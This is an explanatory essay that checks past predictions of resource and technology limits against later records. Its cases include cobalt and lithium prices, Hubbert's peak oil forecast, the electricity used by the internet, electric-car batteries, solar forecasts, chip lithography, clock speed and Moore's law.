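A price can rise because supply has fallen or because demand has grown. If a mine floods, the price rises and users get less metal, but if a new product that uses the metal sells well, the price rises and users get more. Rapid progress often raises demand in this way, so a sceptic who cites only the price may be citing evidence that the technology is succeeding. Kiel and colleagues list other causes that have little to do with scarcity, including cartels, speculation and political trouble in producing countries.

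A material's share of the total cost also matters. If a metal accounts for 2 per cent of the cost of a machine, tripling its price makes the machine 4 per cent more expensive, which few buyers will notice. If it accounts for 40 per cent, the same rise adds 80 per cent.

To show that a material held a technology back, one needs evidence about quantities. The most direct evidence is that manufacturers could not fill orders, or had to idle factories, because they could not get the material. Output should also fall below an earlier forecast and catch up once supplies recover. The case is stronger if output of a rival design that doesn't use the material keeps growing in the meantime. A low price does not rule out a bottleneck, since governments sometimes cap prices and ration supplies.

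### Cobalt and lithium in electric cars

Electric cars provide a recent test, with good records of both prices and sales. In the 2010s, most of their batteries contained cobalt and nearly all contained lithium. Between late 2016 and early 2018, as carmakers announced new electric models, the price of cobalt rose from about $30,000 a ton to more than $90,000. Lithium had a larger spike a few years later. In China, the price of lithium carbonate, the form in which much of the metal is traded, rose from about $7,000 a ton in late 2020 to about $80,000 in late 2022.

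RJ Scaringe, who runs the American carmaker Rivian, warned in April 2022 that the coming shortage of battery cells would be far larger than the computer chip shortage then closing car factories. He said that 90 to 95 per cent of the supply chain the industry would need within ten years did not yet exist.

Carmakers got around cobalt mostly by switching to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel. These batteries store less energy for their weight but are cheaper, and Chinese manufacturers had improved them enough for ordinary cars. According to the International Energy Agency, their share of the electric-car battery market rose from less than a fifth in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. Meanwhile, mines in the Congo and Indonesia expanded, and cobalt became so cheap that in February 2025 the Congo, which mines about three-quarters of the world's supply, suspended exports.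 By the end of the year the price had more than doubled, although the ore was no scarcer than before.

Lithium was harder to replace because the phosphate batteries need it too, so new supply eased the shortage instead. World mine production nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, and by early 2024 the Chinese price had fallen more than 80 per cent from its peak.

The spike did make batteries more expensive. A mid-sized car battery takes roughly 40 kilograms of lithium carbonate, which would have cost about $300 at the 2020 price and $3,200 at the peak. Many manufacturers paid less because they had long-term contracts. Even so, BloombergNEF, a research firm that surveys battery prices every year, found that the average pack became 7 per cent more expensive in 2022, the first increase since its survey began in 2010. Without the spike, batteries would probably have kept getting cheaper that year.

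Electric car sales grew by about 55 per cent in 2022, when lithium was most expensive, and by about 35 per cent in 2023, as its price collapsed. If a lithium shortage had been holding sales back, growth should have been slower in 2022 and faster in 2023. The comparison is not clean, because part of the difference came from Chinese buyers hurrying to use a subsidy that expired at the end of 2022. But the longer record also fits poorly with a binding shortage. In 2019 the International Energy Agency projected sales of 23 million electric vehicles in 2030 under existing and announced policies, and sales had already reached about 20 million in 2025.

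Both metals count as "bypassed" up to 2025, because sales exceeded the forecast even though manufacturers could not get enough of either metal at the old price. Scaringe's warning covered the ten years to 2032, so it is too early to judge that warning.

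## Energy: predicted shortages against measured supply and demand

Energy records allow a better test than metal prices alone, which could not show whether a shortage had held anything back. Oil companies report how many barrels they pump, and utilities meter the electricity they sell, so anyone can check a predicted shortage against quantities as well as prices.

### Hubbert and peak oil

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of American oilmen that US oil production would peak within about 15 years. Production was growing fast at the time. American wells had taken 80 years to produce the first half of their total output through 1955, and only 16 years to produce the second half.

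Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned from the shape of a graph. If *P* is the amount of oil produced each year, the area under the graph of *P* against time is the total amount ever produced:

*Q* = ∫ *P* d*t*

The production curve starts at zero and, for a finite resource, must end at zero. An estimate of *Q*, the total amount that will ever be produced, therefore fixes the area under the curve but not its shape. Hubbert put *Q* at 150 billion barrels for the United States. He used graph paper on which each square stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the curve had to equal six squares. Past production had filled two. The other four had to hold some further growth and then a long decline, because old fields run down slowly. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw such a curve without a peak at about 1965.

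He then added another 50 billion barrels, equal to eight East Texas oil fields, which moved the predicted peak only to 1970. If the production curve is roughly symmetrical, the peak comes when half the oil has been pumped. An extra 50 billion barrels delays the peak only by the time it takes to pump 25 billion, which is less than a decade at 3 billion a year.

US production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in its *Petroleum Overview, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. By 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Hubbert was less accurate about the amounts than the timing. His curve peaked at 8.2 million barrels a day, and IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* puts actual output in 2000 at 2.3 times what the curve implied. Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956, explains only part of that gap,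 since it produced about a sixth of American oil in 2000.

A peak on the predicted date doesn't prove that oil was scarce. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, gives the example of Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, whose output followed a bell curve because customers stopped buying it, while plenty remained in the ground. American oil still had customers, since imports rose from 3.4 million barrels a day in 1970 to 8.8 million in 1977. The world price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, yet output outside Alaska fell from 9.4 million barrels a day in 1970 to 7.0 million in 1980. Federal price controls weakened the incentive to drill during those years, but after they ended in 1981, output only held steady until 1985. Producers apparently could not raise it much with the methods they had.

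Those methods changed in the 2000s, when companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to get "tight oil" out of shale and other rock too dense for oil to flow to an ordinary well. EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48* (2025) shows output from older types of onshore well falling from 2.6 to 2.1 million barrels a day between 2010 and 2024, while tight oil rose from 0.8 to 8.9 million. Total US production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

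Hubbert had counted only oil that producers could recover with existing techniques. He expected better techniques to slow the decline without postponing the peak. But his own paper included a counterexample from Illinois, where oil production had peaked early in the century and then declined for about 25 years. Companies began exploring there with the seismograph in 1937, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert expected a third peak in Illinois, yet he drew only one for the country as a whole.

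In 1957 a critic, Richard Gonzalez, replied that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low. He was right about the amount, since the United States had produced 239 billion by 2021, although Hubbert was right about the date. A 1956 forecast that American output would keep growing after 1970 therefore gets the verdict "delayed", by 48 years.

Hubbert's forecast for the world failed sooner. Assuming a total of 1,250 billion barrels, he predicted a peak around 2000, at about 34 million barrels a day according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011). Actual production in 2000 was 68.5 million, according to EIA's *World Crude Oil Production* (2012), and by 2025 it had risen to about 86 million. There was far more conventional oil than Hubbert had assumed. Shale cannot explain the miss in 2000, because conventional fields still supplied 97 per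 cent of the world's oil that year, as the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025). By 1969 Hubbert had raised his upper estimate to 2,100 billion barrels, which implied a peak of 103 million barrels a day in 2000 and was too high. The verdict for the world is "never bound".

Shale has mattered more since then, and the conventional share had fallen to 77 per cent by 2024. Applying these shares to crude production gives about 66 million barrels a day of conventional oil both in 2000 and now. The calculation is rough because the IEA's shares cover a slightly wider category than crude, but it suggests that conventional production has hardly grown in a quarter of a century. Hubbert may therefore have been partly right that conventional production would stop growing, although it did so at twice the level he expected and total production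 kept growing.

Some of Hubbert's followers made bolder predictions. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes dated the world oil peak to Thanksgiving Day 2005, and the engineer Richard Duncan expected falling production to return humanity to hunting and gathering. Hubbert himself thought nuclear power would replace oil, so he did not expect industry to run short of energy. Like Crookes, he warned of a shortage and named a substitute, though the oil shortage has so far not arrived.

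### The internet and the power grid

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by the lawyer Peter Huber and the energy consultant Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8 per cent of US electricity, and that all digital equipment used about 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, includes the article and a long email argument between Mills and Lovins, an energy analyst.

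Huber and Mills wanted more power stations. They did not predict that the internet would run out of power and stop. Mills told Congress in February 2000 that the only sensible energy policy was to expand the supply of cheap, reliable electricity, and he warned that limits on coal under the Kyoto climate treaty would conflict with rising demand. The Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association, had published the detailed calculations, and Mills was its scientific adviser.

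Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California went through those calculations item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. They found that most of the total came from a few assumptions about how many machines there were and how much power each used. The table gives the five largest items in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

| Equipment | Mills | Koomey and colleagues | Main reason for the difference |
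|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts per machine, including cooling, instead of 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | One server can host several sites, and each server uses a fifth of the power |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's own figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts per PC instead of 1,000 |
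| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 200 watts per PC, and mostly 7 hours online a week instead of 12 |

Mills had in effect assumed that a typical mainframe used nearly as much power as Berkeley's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world. He had also counted websites as if each needed its own server. With the corrections, the internet used about an eighth of the electricity he had claimed. Some of the replacement figures were guesses too, such as five websites per server, but most of the errors were too large for those guesses to matter. The researchers measured a PC with a 17-inch monitor and found that it drew 135 watts.

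In a later, fuller count, Berkeley Lab (2001) reported that office and network equipment used 74 terawatt-hours in 1999, about 2 per cent of US electricity. Including telephone switching and the manufacture of chips and computers raised the share to 3 per cent, about a quarter of the 13 per cent that Huber and Mills had given for all digital equipment.

National sales figures supported the same conclusion. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) quotes the head of the EIA, who told the same hearing that electricity sales had grown by 2.6 per cent a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1 per cent a year since, although the internet had spread and economic growth had sped up. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which paid for Koomey's work, had a stake in the answer because it also ran a programme to promote efficient office equipment, but the dispute was mostly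 about wattages that anyone could check with a meter.

The projection was even less accurate than the estimate. In a later study, Koomey estimated that data centres used roughly 2 per cent of American electricity in 2010. Data centres are only part of the digital economy, but home and office computers used far too little electricity to make up the difference. Total US electricity sales grew by only about 9 per cent between 1999 and 2009, too little for a boom of the size that Huber and Mills expected.

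Their article already contained some of the reasons. It quoted an industry forecast that a leading chip would go from 21 million transistors to 1,400 million in about a decade while its power rose from 90 watts to 175. That is 67 times as many transistors for about twice the power. It also mentioned a new router that handled 16 times the traffic of its predecessor on the same power. They believed that growth in use would outrun these savings, partly because they thought internet traffic was doubling every three months, which is sixteenfold growth in a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year.

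If someone had used the Forbes figures to argue that an electricity shortage would hold back the internet in the 2000s, the verdict would be "never bound".

### Batteries and the electric car

In 1900 American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol ones, but batteries were a real bottleneck because they were heavy and held little energy. Thomas Edison spent most of the next decade developing a nickel-iron battery to replace lead-acid ones. In January 1914 Henry Ford told the New York Times that he and Edison hoped to start making a cheap electric car within a year. He said the problem so far had been building a light battery that could go long distances without recharging. Ford had identified the limiting factor, but his forecast was too optimistic, and the car never went on sale.

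Petrol cars also gained from electric starters, which removed the need to crank the engine by hand, from cheap fuel, and from the lack of electricity on most farms. The historian David Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), argues that electric vehicles might have kept a larger place in cities if companies had organized them better, for example by renting out and swapping batteries. Better organization could have saved the electric taxi and delivery van, but it would have done little for a family driving across the country.

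The battery was still the obstacle eighty years later. In 1990 California's air-quality regulator ruled that 2 per cent of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 must produce no exhaust, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. An expert panel warned in 1995 that good enough batteries would not be ready in time, and the regulator dropped the early targets the following year. General Motors' EV1, released in 1996, carried more than half a ton of lead batteries and had a range of well under 100 miles.

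The table shows that batteries improved slowly at first and then quickly. The 1991 row is for a bare cell, but the later rows are for complete packs, which hold less energy per kilogram than their cells because they also contain casing, wiring and cooling. Costs are in 2018 or 2019 dollars.

| Date | Battery | Watt-hours per kilogram | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | Lead-acid, in early electric cars | Roughly 20 | No comparable figure |
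| 1991 | Sony's first lithium-ion cells | About 80 | About $7,500 |
| 1996 | Lead-acid, in the EV1 | About 31 | No comparable figure |
| 2010 | Lithium-ion, in the Nissan Leaf | About 80 | About $1,180 (market average) |
| 2017 | Lithium-ion, in the Tesla Model 3 | About 165 | About $220 (market average) |

A car with a 300-mile range needs a battery of about 80 kilowatt-hours. With the EV1's lead batteries, that would weigh 2.6 tonnes, before allowing for the extra energy needed to move the battery itself. At the Model 3 battery's energy per kilogram, it would weigh less than half a tonne. Lithium-ion cells had solved the weight problem by 1991, but the same battery would have cost $600,000 at that year's price, $94,000 in 2010 and less than $18,000 in 2017. So the limit moved from weight to cost, much as correcting one of Hughes's reverse salients tends to expose another.

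Carmakers did little to remove the battery bottleneck. Exxon paid for early research on rechargeable lithium batteries in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and then lost interest. Sony brought lithium-ion cells to market for its video cameras, and makers of laptops and phones paid for the next fifteen years of improvement. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of cells of the kind used in laptops. The firms Rosenberg described solved problems they faced every day, but carmakers mostly waited for the electronics industry, which would pay far more for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, to improve batteries.

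Electric cars became practical even though batteries never matched the energy density of petrol, which is about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of an equivalent petrol car, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and most drivers want a few hundred miles of range, much less than a battery with petrol's energy density would provide. A sceptic who argued that batteries had to match petrol would have been right that they would fall short, but wrong that this would make electric cars impractical.

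The verdict is "delayed". The kind of cheap electric car Ford had planned arrived about 95 years late, if we count the Nissan Leaf. Battery cars reached a tenth of new sales in California around 2022, about nineteen years after the original target.

### Official forecasts of solar power

The IEA advises the governments of rich countries on energy, and its yearly *World Energy Outlook* is probably the most widely used set of energy projections. For about two decades, its projections for solar power were far too low. According to Energy Bulletin, in 2000 the agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020. The actual figure was more than 700 gigawatts.

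Later editions also underestimated solar growth. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's journalism site, compares IEA outlooks published from 2002 to 2010 with the actual figures for 2015. The agency had expected between 1 and 5 gigawatts of new solar capacity that year, but the world added 50. In 2018, the agency's main scenario still showed yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added about 600 gigawatts in 2024.

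The projections went wrong in the same way each time. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency updated its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then drew a nearly flat line from there. Because all fifteen editions made the same assumption, they are closer to one mistake than to fifteen independent ones. Even short-term forecasts were too low. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's May 2021 forecast of new renewable capacity for that year was nearly 40 per cent above its forecast from twelve months earlier.

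The flat line came from assumptions about policy and cost. The main scenario included only policies that governments had adopted or announced. Solar power was expensive in the 2000s, so in the model it grew about as fast as existing subsidies would pay for. The model also assumed that its costs would fall slowly. But governments kept adding new support, first in Germany and later in China, and manufacturers used the growing sales to make panels cheaper. The price of panels fell by about nine-tenths between 2010 and 2020. Subsidies thus made later solar capacity less dependent on subsidies, an effect that the projections largely missed.

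The agency has said that its scenarios describe what would happen under a given set of policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single edition but a weaker one of a long series, since governments had been adding solar policies for years and many readers treated the main scenario as a forecast.

Purified silicon, which most solar panels use, also ran short. In 2008 its spot price went above $400 a kilogram, roughly ten times its level a few years before, but solar installations still more than doubled that year. New factories opened, and by the end of 2012 silicon cost about $20 a kilogram.

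Solar power was expensive when the agency made its early projections, but growth continued because manufacturing brought the cost down. The cost argument against forecasts of rapid growth is therefore classed as "bypassed". Solar supplied 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, when its output grew by 30 per cent, according to the Energy Institute. Extending the earlier growth rate would have come much closer than the official projections, which fits Mullins's finding that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than most.

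*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a study covered by pv magazine, examined every one of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The agency still misjudged one of the main ways of supplying that energy.

### From an estimate of demand to a limit

A meter can show how much electricity a machine uses today, so Huber and Mills could have avoided a fivefold error by measuring a few PCs before publishing. If their figures had been right, digital equipment would have used 13 of every 100 units of electricity in 1999. For it to reach half the total in ten years while everything else stayed at 87 units, it would have had to grow to 87 units as well, bringing the total to 174. The grid would have had to expand by 74 per cent over the decade, or 5.7 per cent a year.

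American utilities had done more than that before. They more than doubled their output in the 1950s and doubled it again in the 1960s. So even a correct forecast would only have shown how much the utilities needed to build, which is how Huber and Mills themselves used it. To argue from it that the country would run short of electricity, a sceptic would have had to explain why utilities could no longer build at their old pace. Slow permits or a lack of investment might have been good reasons, but neither has anything to do with how much power a computer uses.

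Sales figures also leave out demand that utilities did not meet. If a utility turns away a new factory, the utility's sales stay flat, just as they would if nobody had wanted to build one. As with metals, evidence of a shortage has to come from unfilled orders, such as waiting lists for grid connections. The same applies to claims since 2020 about electricity for AI data centres.

An engineer in 1914 could make the case against the electric car without estimating demand, by weighing a battery, measuring how much energy it held, and calculating that a long-distance car would need a battery heavier than the car itself.

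## Computer chips: predicted physical limits against achieved performance

A short formula gave the smallest feature that light could print on a chip, and from 1977 experts used it to predict that chipmakers would soon have to stop using light. Chipmakers still use light, although the latest kind has a wavelength close to that of X-rays. In 2002, by contrast, Intel expected processors to run more than ten times faster by 2010, but heat halted the increase in speed almost immediately.

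### How light prints a circuit

Chipmakers build a circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They pattern each layer by photolithography. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and project onto it the image of a patterned template, the mask. They then strip away the resist that the light has hit, and the remaining pattern guides the next step, such as adding material. A chip of the early 1990s could go through this process as many as twenty times, and each layer had to line up with the ones below. Finer features allow smaller circuits, which run faster and cooler.

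Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the history of the machines that do this, using interviews with more than a hundred people and records of every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986. The formula that experts relied on is the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The constant *k*₁ reflects many of the other factors, including the resist's chemistry and how well the factory controls its process.

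In 1977 experts took *k*₁ to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. The machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so they could print features as small as about 2,600 nanometres, or 2.6 micrometres. Experts doubted that anyone could use light with a wavelength much below 240 nanometres, which put the limit at 1.44 micrometres. They expected X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to replace light within about ten years.

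### How the constants moved

The aperture limit came partly from chipmakers' need for depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. They needed some depth because a wafer is never perfectly flat. Depth of focus is roughly half the wavelength divided by the square of the aperture, so widening the aperture reduces depth faster than it improves detail. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With *k*₁ at 1, the two formulas then allow an aperture of at most one sixth, or 0.167.

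Chipmakers learned to work with less depth of focus as they approached the supposed limit. By the early 1990s the best factories needed a depth of focus no greater than the feature size, which raised the permitted numerical aperture to 0.5. Lens makers produced apertures that engineers would have thought impossible five years earlier. Better resists and tighter process control lowered *k*₁ to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research.

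The last two rows of the table use the wavelength, aperture and feature size given in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Together, these figures imply the value of *k*₁. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

| Stage | *k*₁ | Aperture | Wavelength (nm) | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of 1977 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 436 | 2,600 |
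| Limit predicted in the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 240 | 1,440 |
| With the larger lenses of the 1980s | 1.0 | 0.43 | 240 | 560 |
| With better factory processes | 0.8 | 0.43 | 240 | 450 |
| With the best research processes | 0.5 | 0.43 | 240 | 280 |
| Standard EUV machine | 0.32 | 0.33 | 13.5 | 13 |
| Newest EUV machine | 0.33 | 0.55 | 13.5 | 8 |

The smallest feature shrank about 325-fold between the first row and the last. Shorter wavelengths account for a factor of 32, and larger apertures and lower *k*₁ each account for a factor of about 3. So the experts were right that very large gains would need much shorter wavelengths, but they missed a tenfold gain from lenses and processes, which let chipmakers delay the switch for decades.

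The 1.44-micrometre limit counts as "bypassed". The machines of 1977 could not have printed anything finer, but engineers changed the machines, so circuits kept shrinking.

### Why experts mistook current performance for a physical limit

Henderson found that the figure of 0.167 rested on assumptions that experts had stopped noticing. The machines that dominated the market from 1974 to 1980 focused light with mirrors, a design whose aperture is very hard to enlarge. Machines with glass lenses can have larger apertures, but they appeared only in 1978, and until 1980 it was unclear whether chipmakers would adopt them widely. Experts also thought there was little left to discover about making lenses. Then Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs that took Western rivals some years to match.

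Like Bickerton, the experts had ruled out only one design. Their error was harder to spot because the formula was correct and its constants seemed fixed by nature. After years of small improvements to the same machine, people had little reason to ask why *k*₁ was 1, although its value depended on many details of manufacturing that they only partly understood.

These beliefs affected investment. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were designed to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying, because optical machines had improved so much. X-ray masks were also fragile and had to be the same size as the finished circuit, whereas optical masks could be five times larger.

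Henderson chose this case because optical lithography had lasted unexpectedly long, so, like Clarke's examples, it is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. The experts of 1994 were also wrong. They put the new limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years. Instead, chipmakers moved to 193-nanometre ultraviolet light and used it for the finest layers until the late 2010s.

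Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, describes one of the methods that made this possible. Engineers use computers to distort the mask so that its blurred image on the wafer has the right shape. Markov notes that 193-nanometre light should not have been able to print 65-nanometre features, yet chipmakers used it for the generations named 45 to 22 nanometres. Those names exaggerate the achievement, since by then they no longer matched the spacing of the wires. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical minimum for *k*₁, which puts the limit for this light at about 35 nanometres. That limit held for a single exposure, but chipmakers got past it by splitting a dense pattern between two or more exposures, at extra cost.

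The X-ray forecasts eventually came true in a sense, since EUV light is close to the X-ray range. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, the engineer Fabian Pease (2005) reviewed the failed rivals of optical lithography and concluded that a new method has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. He called it irrational that companies were still working on 13-nanometre X-rays, and saw no prospect of displacing optical machines within a decade. He was right about the decade, because the first commercial chips made with EUV light appeared around 2018. But ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV, and now sells the machines for every leading-edge factory.

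### Clock speed: a limit that held

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions a second. For about thirty years it rose because of a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the rule as a formula for the power that a chip uses per square millimetre, nearly all of which turns into heat:

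power density = transistors per area × capacitance × clock speed × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge a transistor has to move for each volt. Suppose engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by 1.4. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, each with 1/1.4 of the capacitance, and they can switch 1.4 times as fast. The square of the voltage falls by half. Multiplying these changes gives 2 × 1/1.4 × 1.4 × 1/2 = 1, so the chip runs no hotter than before.

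The rule failed because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) explains that lowering the voltage at which the transistor switches on makes this leak grow exponentially. Engineers could not lower that threshold any further, so they could not keep cutting the supply voltage. If the voltage stays constant, the last factor is 1 instead of 1/2, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

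In 1999, Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's processor research labs, warned that power had replaced manufacturing as the constraint on processors. A chart in his *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* showed Intel's chips already producing more heat per square centimetre than a hot plate and heading towards the level of a nuclear reactor. Engineers had added to the heat by doubling the clock speed with each generation, when better transistors alone would have raised it by 50%.

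Pat Gelsinger, also of Intel, accepted the warning but still expected much faster chips. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) calculated that existing trends would make chips impossibly power-hungry, then predicted that a processor in 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz. In March 2002, as Intel's chief technology officer, he told a trade show that a typical desktop computer would reach 30 GHz by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). IT World Canada reported a lower figure of 15 GHz from a speech in Tokyo, shortly before Intel launched its first 3 GHz chip.

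He had reasons for confidence. In 1989 Intel had predicted that processors in 2000 would run at more than 250 MHz, and they reached 1.5 GHz, six times that figure. Clock speeds had been doubling about every two years, and extending that trend from the 2.2 GHz of early 2002 gives 35 GHz in 2010. Mullins found that forecasts based on a numerical trend did best, but this trend depended on falling voltage, which anyone could have checked separately.

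| Forecast for 2010 | Gelsinger | What chips reached in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 20–30 GHz | Under 4 GHz on Intel's chips, 5.2 GHz on IBM's fastest mainframe chip |
| Transistors on a processor | 1 billion | About 1.2 billion on Intel's largest desktop chip |
| Operations per second | 1 trillion | About 0.1 trillion on main processors, more than 1 trillion on graphics chips |

Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have been too awkward to cool. That November it released one at 3.8 GHz. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) points out that ten years later nobody had doubled that speed in a standard commercial chip. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, and hobbyists have reached about 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium. The verdict on the argument that power would prevent 30 GHz is "held", because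 someone identified power as the limit in advance and chips are still far from that speed sixteen years after the forecast's target date.

Engineers had overcome earlier power limits by changing the type of transistor. Naffziger (2006) listed two such changes in a talk to other engineers and said, "We've been bailed out by technology in the past". This time no replacement was ready, so a sceptic in 1999 who doubted the power limit because engineers had overcome earlier ones would have been wrong.

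Pollack was less accurate about how designers would stay within the power limit. In his calculation for a fixed power budget, he assumed that clock speed would keep rising by half with each generation and that chips would get smaller. Designers instead held clock speed nearly constant and added transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2004 with one from 2014. The newer chip had about eleven times as many transistors and used less power, but its clock was only slightly faster.

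### More processors in place of faster ones

Designers used many of the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, which was one of Pollack's suggestions. Under the power formula, if a designer cuts both the clock speed and the voltage of a core by 20 per cent, its power falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or about 51 per cent, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and can do 60 per cent more work, if programmers can divide the work between them.

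Borkar and Chien doubted that adding cores would be enough to achieve the thirtyfold gain in performance that the industry expected by 2020. They estimated that six large cores would deliver six times the throughput and thirty small ones about thirteen times, so they argued for including circuits specialized for particular tasks.

Graphics chips carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time, which suits both images and neural networks, and AI companies now depend on them. Nvidia's leading chip for scientific computing performed about 1 trillion operations a second in 2010. Its 2020 successor performed about 20 trillion at the same precision, and more than 300 trillion at the lower precision that is good enough for most AI. It used more power, but less than twice as much.

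For total computing power, the verdict on the power limit is "bypassed". The limit still applies to programs in which each step needs the result of the one before, because extra cores cannot speed those up. For thirty years, forecasting more arithmetic had looked the same as forecasting faster programs. In 2002, it was reasonable to forecast that computers would do a thousand times more arithmetic, but not that every program would run a thousand times faster.

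### Predictions of the end of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would keep doubling every year until 1975, when it would reach about 64,000. The most complex chip on his 1975 chart, a memory chip, had about 32,000, half the predicted number but close for a forecast of a thousandfold increase. Moore (1995) looked back on this forecast and his less famous one from 1975 in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*.

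For his second forecast, Moore separated the causes of past progress. Larger chips and finer lines accounted for a little more than half, and the rest came from what he called "cleverness", mostly packing components more tightly. By 1975 the densest memory chips had no wasted space left, so he expected growth to slow from doubling every year to every two years.

This bottleneck argument against continued yearly doubling held. Moore even expected the old trend to last another five years, because he knew that Intel was about to announce large memory chips. He trusted this inside information over his own calculation, which would have given a better forecast. Stray radiation from the packaging corrupted the data in the chips, so they never went on sale, and the slowdown began immediately.

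Moore's doubts about lithography proved less accurate. In 1995 he could not see how conventional optics would go below 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that he and others had said the same about one micrometre, but thought that this time the materials would force a change. Chipmakers went below 0.18 micrometres around 2000, still using lenses. According to InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’*, he later said that the way forward was unclear below 30 nanometres, because "there is always some type of catastrophe in the future".

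By 1995 Moore was just as worried about money. A typical piece of factory equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and new factories cost more than $2 billion. If the chip industry kept growing at its old rate, it would account for 1 per cent of the world economy by about 2005 and 10 per cent by 2025. He thought its share was unlikely to rise much above 1 per cent, so he expected that companies would eventually be unable to afford progress at the old pace. The industry's growth did slow, and its sales in 2024 were about 0.6 per cent of world output. The industry coped with rising costs partly because most companies stopped making leading-edge chips. More than twenty made them around 2000, and only three do now.

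The analyst Dan Hutcheson has argued against predictions of this kind since the 1990s. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he puts his record on Moore's law at 38 to 0. He does not list the 38 cases, so nobody else can check what he counted as a prediction or a win.

A list would not settle the matter either. Moore's law can end only once, and until it does, every predicted end date that has passed is wrong. Hutcheson's record would therefore be perfect until the end, however close that was. The 38 cases would suggest that such warnings come true less than about 8 per cent of the time if they were independent tests, but many of them probably concerned the same few obstacles, so they count as far fewer than 38 tests.

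The score also depends on whether Moore's law means a doubling every two years, which one could reasonably say has ended, or only that chips keep improving, which one can say continues. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, thought that memory chips would probably keep growing in capacity until 2010, and quoted an industry roadmap projecting 8 gigabytes on a chip by that year. The largest memory chips on sale in 2010 held half a gigabyte. Intel took about five years, from 2014 to 2019, to move volume production from one generation of processors to the next, a step that had usually taken two.

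### Effort, density and cost

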